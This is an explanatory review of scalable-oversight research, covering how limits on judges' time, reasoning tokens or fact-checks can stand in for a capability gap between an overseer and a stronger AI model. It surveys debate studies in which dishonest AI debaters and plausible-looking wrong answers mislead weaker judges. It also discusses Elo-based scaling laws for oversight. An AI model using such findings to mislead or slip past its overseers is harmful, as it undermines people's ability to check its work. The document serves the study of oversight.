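# Varying judges' time to measure how oversight weakens as the gap to the model grows

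## How can a judge's time limit stand for a gap in ability?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It arises because language models are usually trained to behave well using human judgment. People compare or grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that earned good grades. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this feedback has to stay accurate even when models reach and pass expert level. If graders can no longer tell a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, training rewards the model for plausible proofs whether or not they are correct.

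Here, the judge is the person or AI model that decides whether an answer is right (the literature also uses "overseer"). The overseen model produces the answers or arguments that the judge assesses. The gap is how far that model exceeds the judge on the task, by whatever measure. Small gaps have existed for years. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested that GPT-3, an early large language model, already had the potential to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, though it did not reliably do so. Researchers worry about a much wider gap, where a model outperforms every available human judge on most tasks.

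Experiments on that wider gap are difficult because nobody can score the judge if nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right. Researchers therefore need a stand-in that they can build today. The questions must have known answers that the judge can't reliably find alone, and the model must do better than the judge.

### The sandwich design

Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less able than the model at the task and one more able. The less able group supervises the model, and success means reproducing the judgments the more able group would have made. In one of her examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both languages. Then people fluent in only one, perhaps with a dictionary, try to get equally good translations out of a model. In another, people who cannot program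 take the place of expert software engineers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an experimental procedure. The model in the middle has most of the knowledge that the task needs but does not reliably use it to give good answers. The non-experts may question the model however they like, but they may not take any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then check whether they are right. This check is meant to catch mistakes that might come to light only through their consequences if the model surpassed all human experts.

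Hiring experts is expensive, so Bowman and colleagues also allowed a simpler version in which an answer key replaces them. The judge answers multiple-choice questions, and the researchers count the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. The original three roles are still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert supervises a model, and an expert then assesses how well the resulting document matches what the user wanted.

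All these versions need a judge who is weaker than the model. The experimenter decides how to arrange that, and there are two main ways.

### Less time, or a weaker judge

One way to simulate a gap in ability between a judge and a model is to give a competent judge too little time. A time budget is the longest a judge may spend on one judgment. For an AI judge, the equivalent is a limit on reasoning tokens (the small units of text in which a language model works through a problem) or on queries to a source of information.

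*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a short time limit can reduce readers' accuracy. Its 6,737 four-option questions are about stories and articles that average roughly 5,000 tokens. Five crowd workers tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. On about half of the questions, most of the five workers answered wrong. When other workers read the text without a time limit, the majority answer of three readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions. Majority voting slightly inflates the 93.5% figure, but both conditions used ordinary readers and the same kind of question, so most of the difference presumably comes from the time limit.

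A time limit is easy to confuse with a different restriction, hiding the text altogether. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with the same collection of stories. Their judges saw the question, the possible answers and a transcript of two AI debaters arguing, but never the story itself. No amount of extra time would have let them read it. Under a time limit the whole story is open to the judge and what runs short is the chance to use it, so the experimenter can make the restriction as mild or as severe as the experiment requires. (One could hide part of a text instead, but then it matters which part.)

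The other way is to pair a weaker judge with a stronger model, without varying the judge's time. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, argue for opposite answers in debates, and used four language models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a similar pairing to ask whether hearing a debate helps a weak judge grade a stronger model's answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate in front of several weaker models and people with no expertise in the subject. Before reading any argument, those people chose the right one of two statements 48.5% of the time, which is about chance.

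Kenton and colleagues give a reason to prefer this second way. A superhuman system would differ from people in many abilities at once, such as reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so an experimental gap should come from differences in ability and not only from information that one side lacks. Their argument was about experiments with hidden texts, but it also applies to time limits. A reader who has two minutes for a story misses most of it, but still has an adult's vocabulary, common sense and grasp of argument, and could check the answer if given half an hour. A person checking a superhuman model's proof might not be able to do so even with more time.

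An experimenter can vary the time limit while keeping the judge, the questions and the overseen model the same, and can test as many limits as the budget for judges allows. Using AI judges of different strengths gives less control, because they come only in the strengths that their developers happened to release, and two of them differ in much besides strength. The difference in their strength is also hard to measure. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark leaderboards to establish that their debater was more capable than their judges, and they concede that this is a limited measure.

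Minutes are easy to count, but they are not units of ability. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues with a five-minute limit, one participant reached 89% accuracy unaided, while the other four averaged 49%. The same time limit left four people far behind an informed reader and one person barely behind.

### From one limit to a curve

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) uses a science-fiction story about a space pilot called Si Pond. The judge must decide whether Si's humility is shown by his not realising that he would count as a celebrity in a bar called the Kudos Room, or by his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The first option is correct. Most stories in the collection are about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A judge can find the watch in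 seconds with a keyword search, but finding it isn't enough to decide which scene shows Si's humility.

Suppose judges answer a few hundred questions of this type. Their accuracy is the share they get right. The chance level is the accuracy of a judge who guesses, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Judges with no time to read the text can still score above chance, because the wording of the options can hint at the answer. Pang and colleagues trained one model that answered 43.3% of their four-option questions correctly without access to the texts. To find the bottom of the curve, an experimenter has to include a condition in which judges see only the question and its options.

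The untimed ceiling is the accuracy that the same judges reach with no time limit. It is usually below 100%, because careful readers still make mistakes and some questions are open to dispute. In Pang and colleagues' sample, untimed readers scored 97.0% on the easier questions and 89.1% on those that most readers under a time limit got wrong. Using the same judges matters because a figure from other readers may be higher than these judges would ever reach, however long they had. Bowman and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took their figure for informed readers from the earlier work on these stories and did not measure it on their own participants.

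A time limit is binding if judges would use more time if they had it. Two hours for Si Pond's story would bind almost nobody. Even ninety seconds may not bind most judges. When Parrish and colleagues imposed that limit, the typical judge submitted an answer after about 60 seconds. Some limits are generous on purpose. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) set a limit of five minutes after timing judges in a pilot, so that they would have adequate time even for the harder questions. A limit that does not bind cannot be what holds accuracy down, so lengthening it should change little. Judges may be stopping early because they are bored, or because they can earn more by moving to another question than by spending another minute on this one.

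Testing judges at one time limit, even one short enough to lower their accuracy, gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against time. In an invented example, judges score 70% with five minutes per question, 94% with no limit, and 50% by guessing. Five minutes helps but isn't enough, and the score doesn't show how accuracy rose during that time. Perhaps judges learn most of what they need in the first minute and then improve slowly, in which case one minute might already give 65%. Or perhaps they make little progress until they understand the plot, and one minute gives 51%. The difference matters for predicting what happens when the judge falls a little further behind. Cutting the limit from five minutes to one lowers accuracy by 5 points in the first case and by 19 in the second, which is nearly everything the judges had gained over guessing.

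An experimenter can give comparable judges limits of one, two, five, ten or twenty minutes, give others no limit, and plot accuracy against the time allowed. The resulting time–accuracy curve should rise from near chance to the accuracy of the judges with no limit. Shorter limits stand for a larger gap in ability, so reading the curve from right to left shows oversight getting worse as the gap grows.

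The experiment keeps the overseen model fixed and weakens the judge, but in the future researchers have in mind, judges stay roughly as they are and the model gets stronger. The first case can stand for the second only if what matters is the size of the gap between judge and model, regardless of which one changed. A time–accuracy curve doesn't test this assumption, but another way of measuring gaps includes it in its calculations.

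### The gap as a difference in rating

That other way is the Elo rating, best known from chess. A player's rating is a number fitted to wins and losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player beats the other. If the opponent leads by D points, the trailing player wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The 10 and the 400 are conventions inherited from chess. When the players are level, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and p is one half. For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is 0.25 and the power of ten is about 1.78, so p is 1/2.78, or 36%. For a lead of 400 points, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or about 9%. Every further 400 points divides the trailing player's odds by ten, so at 800 points the odds are 1 to 100 and that player wins about 1% of the time.

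The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. If that difference is 400 points, the weaker player has a 9% chance of winning, whether the weaker player lost 400 points or the stronger one gained them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to oversight, treating it as a game that an overseeing AI model wins or loses against a typically more capable model.

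An Elo curve of this sort resembles the time–accuracy curve in that the judge's side does worse as the gap widens. But a judge who knows nothing still answers half of all two-option questions correctly on average, whereas the Elo formula gives a far weaker player an expected score close to zero. The time–accuracy curve also measures the gap in minutes and the Elo curve in rating points, and neither method provides a way to convert between them.

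Three questions remain. What does the time–accuracy curve look like for real judges? Does it measure the same thing as a curve of oversight success against Elo gaps, so that taking some number of minutes from the judge would equal adding some number of Elo points to the model? And can either curve be extrapolated to models far more able than any human judge?

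## What happened when judges were given more or less time?

Parrish and colleagues tested human judges under limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found that accuracy barely changed. They were choosing a time limit for a study of whether written arguments help people answer questions about long stories, not measuring how accuracy varies with time, and they wanted a limit short enough to stop judges from simply reading the story. The result still needs explaining, because if less time stands for a wider gap between judge and model, doubling the time should have narrowed the gap and raised accuracy.

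### Three limits in three rounds

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had to qualify first. Of 140 people who took a reading test on a 3,500-word passage, 77 scored above 85%. A second test used the timed task itself, with extra catch trials (easy questions that check whether people are paying attention), and 57 people passed it. Fifty-five of them took part in the pilot, so its judges could read well and were willing to make an effort.

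Each question had one right and one wrong option, and five judges answered it. In the passage-only condition, judges saw only the full story. In another, they also saw snippets, which were short quotations that a hired writer had picked to support each option. The last condition added the writers' arguments, one for each option, each at most 500 characters long. Judges could think about the question and options for as long as they liked before starting the clock. The story then appeared, with any snippets and arguments beside it. When time ran out, everything disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose.

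In round one, every judge had 60 seconds per question. Several judges who were shown arguments said they couldn't read them in that time, so in round two the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. Accuracy rose only very slightly. In round three, the limit was 120 seconds for half of the questions and 90 for the rest.

Parrish and colleagues report that the time limit made "virtually no difference" over the whole range, and judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The small gain from longer limits was largest in the passage-only condition. The researchers concluded that judges who saw arguments were not held back by a lack of reading time, and they chose a 90-second limit for the main study.

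### Why accuracy stayed flat

Comparing the 60-second judges of round one with the 120-second judges of round three would not isolate the effect of time, because other things also changed between rounds. Judges improved with practice in the main study, where their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. The writers could improve too, since they saw after each round how many judges had picked the option they argued for. They earned 50 cents whenever a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one, so their arguments may have become more misleading as judges got more time to read them. Also, 13 of the 55 judges missed at least one round.

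The time limits can be compared cleanly only within a round, which means 60 seconds against 90 in round two and 90 against 120 in round three. Even these comparisons assume that the two halves of the questions were equally hard. No round included both 60 and 120 seconds. The dip at 120 seconds may be due to chance or to a slightly harder half of the questions.

Judges also often answered well before the 90-second limit. Among the 194 judges in the main study, the median answer took 69 seconds in the passage-only condition, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments, so at least half of the answers came with more than 20 seconds to spare. A 60-second limit would have cut short most answers in the passage-only condition, but fewer than half in the two conditions with snippets. This fits the pilot, where longer limits helped most in the passage-only condition.

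Judges had a financial reason to stop early. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. Parrish and colleagues calculated that a judge who spent 90 seconds on each question and got 65% right would make $16.40 an hour. At 120 seconds per question, the same judge would need to get about 99% right to earn as much. Judges would therefore earn less per hour if they used the extra time that a higher limit gave them. To measure the effect of time, an experiment would have to pay judges by the hour or make them wait for the full period before answering.

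Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than those who were quick. This doesn't show that extra time is worth little, because judges chose their own pace. A slow reader may need 80 seconds to find what a fast one finds in 50, and the two then score the same. Skill also varied a good deal between judges, and those who did well with the passage alone tended to do well with arguments too (a correlation of 0.43). The experimenter has to assign judges' time to learn whether a particular judge would gain from an extra minute.

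Even if every judge had used every second, the range of times would have been narrow relative to the length of a story. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a judge could read 3% to 7% of it in 60 seconds and 7% to 13% in 120. Judges instead search for a word from the question and read the lines around it, and another half minute may add little when the evidence is spread over thousands of words.

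Parrish and colleagues considered whether 120 seconds was still too short, so that judges rushed just as much as they had with 60. They doubted this because they would have expected more variation between judges if it were true. That expectation makes sense if 120 seconds was nearly enough, since the fastest readers would do better before the others did. But 120 seconds was only enough for 13% of the story, so even the fastest readers were far from finishing.

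Judges who saw only the passage had plenty of room to improve. When the questions are grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong option, these judges scored between 62.5% and 70.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Judges with snippets scored between 72.3% and 74.0% on the same groups, a gain of 4 to 10 points, and were about 15 seconds faster. Showing judges where to look helped more than an extra half-minute of looking, even though half of the snippets supported the wrong answer.

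It is unclear how much the first minute raised judges' accuracy, because all three conditions showed them the story and no one was scored on the question and options alone. Accuracy might climb quickly while judges search the story, level off for several minutes, and climb again once they have time to read properly. Or it might rise steadily, but too slowly for the pilot to detect. These possibilities imply different formulas for the curve of accuracy against time, and time limits between 60 and 120 seconds can't distinguish them.

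### Studies with a single limit

Bowman and colleagues measured how much a chat assistant helped people answer story questions under the five-minute limit. Five participants each answered the same 100 questions, and another five worked on a set of specialised exam questions. On both tasks, people working with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

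A fixed limit suits that comparison because time stays the same while the help changes. But the benefit of an oversight method can depend on how much time the judge has, and testing only one limit doesn't show how. With half an hour per question, participants could have read each story, and the assistant might have added little. With one minute, they might not have had time to question the assistant.

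One might try to get a slope by joining studies, taking 90 seconds from Parrish and colleagues and five minutes from Bowman and colleagues. The questions came from the same collection, but with two options in one case and four in the other, so the raw scores are not comparable. A rough correction is to ask how far each group got from guessing towards a perfect score:

(accuracy − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

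The four participants in Bowman's study who averaged 49% unaided, with chance at 25%, got 24/75, or 32%, of the way from chance to a perfect score. The passage-only judges, who had 90 seconds and scored 62.5% to 70.2% with chance at 50%, got between 25% and 40% of the way. Bowman's participants had more than three times as long, but the extra time doesn't appear to have helped.

Differences between the studies could easily produce that result. Parrish's team kept only questions with a tempting wrong option. Bowman's team excluded the participant who scored 89% from their analysis. Including that person raises the five-minute average to 57% and the corrected figure to 43%. One participant out of five shifts the estimate by 11 points, which would be enough to hide any ordinary effect of time.

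Another comparison errs in the opposite direction. Some of the questions in the 90-second study came from a group on which at least three of five earlier readers, with 45 seconds and four options, had picked the same wrong answer, so at most 40% were right. With 90 seconds and two options, passage-only judges got 70.2% of such questions right when nothing else had singled them out as hard. This rise overstates the effect of extra time, partly because removing two wrong options makes any question easier. With only five earlier readers per question, some questions also looked hard by chance, and new readers would do better on those even without more time.

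### AI judges with ten tokens or thousands

An experimenter can give an AI judge the same question under two token limits without the first attempt affecting the second. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) did this with 13 small language models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model judged with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and with a limit of 8,192, which let it reason step by step. Three other models were tested only with the larger limit because they always reason before answering and would have used up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

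The judges marked two models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning as correct or incorrect. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, also served as a judge. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts under each budget. The larger budget raised overall accuracy for seven judges and lowered it for six.

| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +22.38 |
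| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | +9.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 |

Phi-4 with ten tokens had the highest score in the comparison. The token budget also changed which judge was better, with Llama-3.1-8B leading Qwen2.5-7B by 9 points at ten tokens but trailing it by 3 at the larger budget.

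These totals hide larger changes in both directions. Eight of the 13 judges did better on mathematics with ten tokens, while eight did better on general reasoning with 8,192. With 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, but fell from 97.74% to 91.59% on GSM-Plus, a set of mathematical word problems. The effect also varied between judges on the same test. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.55% to 75.49% on WinoGrande when it had more tokens.

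Laddha and colleagues examined why Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus dropped from 96.01% to 85.50% when it had space to reason. The new errors clustered on answers with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final result. The judge worked through the other model's plausible-looking steps, which it had no room to do with ten tokens, and approved the answer.

More reasoning also made some judges easier to influence. Laddha's team added instructions telling judges to adopt an attitude, such as strictness or leniency. When told to be strict, Phi-4-mini lost about 1 point with ten tokens and 12 points with 8,192, because it began to reject correct answers. Qwen3-4B instead became harder to influence with more reasoning, as the spread between its best and worst results across six attitudes shrank from 1.39 points to 0.30.

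These results don't reliably show how the accuracy of oversight changes with time. The judges saw the reference answer, and for mathematics a worked solution as well. Checking a final number against an answer key takes little reasoning, so extra reasoning had little to add. The instructions also changed with the budget. Judges with ten tokens were told to look only at the final answer, which was also the only part scored, while judges with 8,192 tokens were told to reason step by step. Some of the losses may therefore come from the instructions rather than the number of tokens.

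The chance level is also hard to determine. On GSM8K, another set of mathematical word problems, the two answering models were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.54% with ten tokens, which means it must have rejected, or failed to rule on, most of the correct answers. With more tokens it reached 74.91%. Much of that gain probably came from losing its bias toward rejection rather than from understanding the problems better.

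Each judge was still tested at only two token budgets, more than 800-fold apart. A judge's accuracy could rise up to 500 tokens and then fall, and these two measurements wouldn't show it. Laddha and colleagues propose testing budgets of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens next, to find out whether the change is gradual or sudden.

### Judging without an answer key

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses to a question, without giving them a reference answer. The judges were Qwen3 models in three sizes, all with a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off. With the mode off, the judge still wrote a short explanation before its verdict.

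All three judges did better with reasoning on three standard collections of such comparisons. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 70.04% to 78.35% and used about 19 times as many tokens. The 4-billion model rose from 81.96% to 86.50% and the 8-billion model from 82.20% to 87.86%, and each used a little over six times as many tokens.

If these gains are spread evenly over the doublings in token use, each doubling adds about 2 percentage points. The even spread is an assumption, since no one tested the budgets in between. The human pilot compared 60 seconds with 120, which is a single doubling. If people improve at roughly the same rate, the extra time would add about 2 points, compared with 4 points from practice alone.

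The gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding. On questions of safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes made the judges worse. The mathematics result is the opposite of what Laddha and colleagues found, even though both teams tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The answer key probably explains most of the difference, because a judge with a key only has to compare two results, while a judge without one has to work out which solution is right.

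One example was a question about how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes an extra factor. Without reasoning, the judge preferred a response that had miscounted the 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the count itself and chose the correct response. Reasoning led to the wrong choice on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge picked the right response without reasoning, but with reasoning it marked that response down for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose the other.

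Whether a judge would use more time is a poor guide to whether more time would help. Zhang and colleagues asked each model judge, before it ruled, whether it needed to think step by step, and the answer was yes in more than 99% of cases, so the answers did not identify the questions where reasoning would help. A ban on reasoning therefore meets the definition of a binding limit for these judges almost every time, yet lifting it changes nothing on many questions. The people in the reading pilot, by contrast, left time unused on questions that they often got wrong.

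The same study includes results that resemble a curve across intermediate budgets. The researchers trained a router, a small program that decides whether the judge should reason about each question, while keeping average token use under a set limit. They tested it on two related 8-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason and one not. Accuracy was 67.32% with no reasoning, 79.37% with about twice as many tokens, and 80.87% with 2.9 times as many. Reasoning on every question took 4.1 times as many tokens as no reasoning and gave 79.93%, slightly below the router's best result.

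This curve rises fast and levels off because the tokens went to well-chosen questions. Each question got full reasoning or none, and the budget determined how many got it, so the curve doesn't show how accuracy changes as a single judgment gets more reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues picked the questions at random, accuracy rose in nearly a straight line between reasoning on no questions and reasoning on all of them. Human judges given one hour for thirty questions could also choose which ones to spend more time on, and would probably do better than judges held to two minutes on each.

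### A budget of fact-checks

A debate experiment from April 2026 varied how many facts the judge could check. Two copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B argued for opposite answers to questions about invented countries. Both had a page describing the country. The judge did not, but could send a limited number of yes-or-no queries to another copy that had the page. There were three debates on each of the 106 questions, and the judge was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

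| Judge's accuracy | 0 queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.4% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 77.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five queries than with none. The larger one made 6 mistakes in 318 debates when it could check nothing, and 30 when it could check two facts. It made no mistakes with 20 queries, but that result comes from only 39 debates. At the 5.3% error rate it had with five queries, it would judge 39 debates without a mistake about one time in eight, so the recovery is less certain than it appears in the table. The smaller judge's differences between one, two and five queries could be due to chance.

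The transcripts suggest two reasons why checking did harm. Sometimes the judge asked whether a true or nearly true claim was correct and was told no. In one debate, it asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the model with the page answered no, and the honest debater lost credibility. Errors of this kind accounted for about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge went from right to wrong. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on the rest.

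The faulty fact-checker is partly a flaw of the set-up, and the larger judge had almost no room to improve on 98.1%. Even so, the results show that the measured effect of extra queries can depend heavily on the smallest number tested. An experimenter who had tested the larger judge only with two, five and 20 queries would have seen accuracy rise from 90.6% to 100% and concluded that every additional check helps.

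## How should accuracy rise with time, and how can the curve be measured?

Psychologists have studied how accuracy depends on time for more than a century, mostly using decisions that take no more than a few seconds. In 1911, Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. When he sorted the answers by how long each had taken, accuracy varied with time in an orderly way, according to *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review by Heitz (2014). Most researchers now think that people collect unreliable pieces of evidence one after another and answer once the evidence favors one option strongly enough. If they have to stop early, a few misleading pieces can decide the answer.

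A judge searching a long story also collects evidence piece by piece, so a similar curve is a reasonable first guess, though minutes of reading may not follow the same pattern as half a second of looking. In 1977, the psychologist Wickelgren argued that experimenters should measure the whole curve instead of one average speed and one average accuracy. He expected accuracy to start no better than chance, then rise steeply after a delay, then level off, according to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*.

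### The formula

Wickelgren's equation for this curve, which *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes as widely used, is

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) when t is greater than δ, and 0 before that.

Here t is the time available and d′ ("d prime") is sensitivity, which measures how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of how right it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary enough that some wrong answers seem better than some right ones. Sensitivity is the difference between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions.

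If a judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, an experimenter can calculate d′ from the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. Each share corresponds to a position on the bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two positions. Accepting 84% of right answers corresponds to about +1 and 16% of wrong ones to about −1, so d′ is about 2. A judge who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of zero. d′ is useful because a lenient judge can look accurate when most answers are right, as they were in the token experiment with mathematical word problems.

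The delay δ is the time before the judge has learned anything useful. The ceiling λ is the sensitivity that the judge approaches with unlimited time, and the rate β determines how quickly sensitivity rises toward that ceiling. Sensitivity reaches about 63% of its ceiling at time δ + 1/β (*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*).

Many oversight experiments ask judges to choose between two options, so the result has to be converted into a percentage. A judge with no bias towards either position picks the option that makes the better impression. The right option leads by d′ on average, and the difference between two independent impressions varies √2 times as much as one impression does. This gives

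accuracy = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ at zero, accuracy is 50%. Four-option questions need a different formula, because the right option then has to beat three others.

### Three invented judges

Suppose three judges answer many two-option questions about stories. Ana has a ceiling λ of 2, a rate β of 1/120 per second and a delay δ of 20 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, she has 40 seconds after the delay, so her sensitivity is 2(1 − e^(−40/120)), or about 0.57. Her accuracy is then Φ(0.57/√2), or about 66%. The same calculation gives 73% at 90 seconds and 79% at 120. With unlimited time she would approach 92%.

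Ben searches for a keyword, reads the lines around it and gets little from the rest of the story. His ceiling λ is only 0.78, but he reaches it fast, with a rate of 1/10 per second and a delay of 5 seconds. Cleo reads slowly and understands very well. Her ceiling is 4, her rate is 1/330 per second and her delay is 8 seconds.

| Judge | 15 s | 30 s | 60 s | 90 s | 2 min | 4 min | 8 min | Ceiling |
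|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 55% | 66% | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Ben | 64% | 69% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Cleo | 52% | 57% | 66% | 73% | 79% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |

Ana and Ben score within two points of each other at 90 seconds, so an experimenter who tested only that limit might think them equally good judges. Testing at 60, 90 and 120 seconds separates them, because Ana gains 13 points from 60 to 120 seconds and Ben gains nothing. But even perfectly precise measurements at these three limits would hardly distinguish Ana from Cleo. Their scores match to the nearest percentage point at each limit, yet with eight minutes Ana is wrong on about one question in 12 and Cleo on about one in 60. A slow rise towards a high ceiling looks much like a faster rise towards a lower one until the faster rise begins to level off.

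A flat stretch like the one in the 60-to-120-second pilot doesn't show where the ceiling is either. Suppose Ben gives up searching after five minutes and starts to read the story from the beginning. He might stay at 71% until then, but reach 81% at ten minutes and 89% at twenty. Wickelgren's equation can't describe this, because its curve rises fastest right after the delay and only slows from there. An experimenter would need to add a second term with its own delay, and would need time limits long enough to reveal that one term isn't enough.

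The three parameters also differ in whether extra time can make up for a poor value. A judge with half Ana's rate would do as well as Ana if given twice as long after the delay. Ben would never reach 92%, even if he searched for a week. A short time limit therefore imitates a slow judge better than it imitates a judge with a low ceiling.

Heitz and Engle used a full curve to separate these possibilities in people. Participants who had scored high or low on a test of working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) had to identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were near chance at the fastest responses and appeared to have the same ceiling, but the low-scoring group's accuracy rose more slowly. A single deadline in the middle would have shown that this group was less accurate, but not that more time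 could close the gap.

### Rising detection in inspection work

Inspecting software or medical images is closer to overseeing an AI model than identifying letters is, because the inspector looks for faults in something that may have none. Inspection studies also extend the evidence from fractions of a second to hours.

In *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students search software for defects, some in a fixed two-hour slot and others for as long as they needed. Five testers with two hours each together found 71% more defects than one tester without a limit, who used 9.9 hours. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of such studies, adds that hurried testers could match the unhurried tester's total with 59% less effort, which is about four hours, or two people. Two people together can't find more defects than the sum of their separate totals, so on average a hurried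 tester must have found at least half as many defects as an unhurried one in about a fifth of the time.

This fits a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, but it gives only two points on that curve. The second point came from testers who decided for themselves when to stop, and they may have lost interest once they had found the obvious defects. The comparison between five people and one concerns a different effect. Five testers notice different defects, so their combined list is longer than one tester's even after someone removes the duplicates. Using five hurried judges instead of one doesn't improve accuracy if all five fall for the same misleading argument.

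*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which time pressure made people more efficient, with no statistically significant fall in how much of the task they got right. Fifty-four participants reviewed software requirements and developed test cases, and the crossover design had people work both with and without time pressure. Under pressure, efficiency rose by 0.65 standard deviations for reviewers and 1.28 for test developers. The pressure may have been too mild to constrain people, or 97 observations may have been too few to detect a modest loss.

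People reach their performance ceiling very early when looking for details in X-ray images. *Effect of observation time on the perception of details in x-ray pictures* (1988) reports no change in how well observers saw details as viewing time fell to one second, and a practically negligible drop at half a second. At a tenth of a second performance fell markedly, and the details would have needed about twice the contrast to make up for it. Testing only one, two and four seconds would have missed the effect of viewing time.

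Whether time appears to affect accuracy can also depend on how accuracy is measured. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse or a first impression of a mammogram* compares radiologists who saw each breast image for half a second with others who had no time limit. The two groups differed significantly in d′ (p = 0.010) but not in AUC (p = 0.197), the chance that an abnormal image gets a more suspicious rating than a normal one. Experimenters should choose the measure before seeing the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one that shows an effect.

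### Assigning the limits

To measure the curve, the experimenter has to assign time limits to judgments at random. Otherwise something else can change along with the limit, as practice did in the reading pilot.

*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* shows how to mix time limits within a block. People judged displays of dots in ten blocks of 36 trials, with six time windows from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. Each block included every window six times, so practice and tiredness affected all six about equally. The researchers fitted a curve directly to the percentage of correct answers. Their formula starts at 50% and approaches 100%, which may suit dots but would be wrong for Ben, whose accuracy stops at 71%. A curve for judges therefore needs a ceiling estimated from the data.

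The dot experiment used equal steps of 0.7 seconds. Judgments about long texts need a much wider range of time limits, so it is better to double the limit each time. Seven limits of 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes span a 64-fold range. Covering the same range in equal steps of 15 seconds would take 64 limits, and most of them would fall where accuracy hardly changes.

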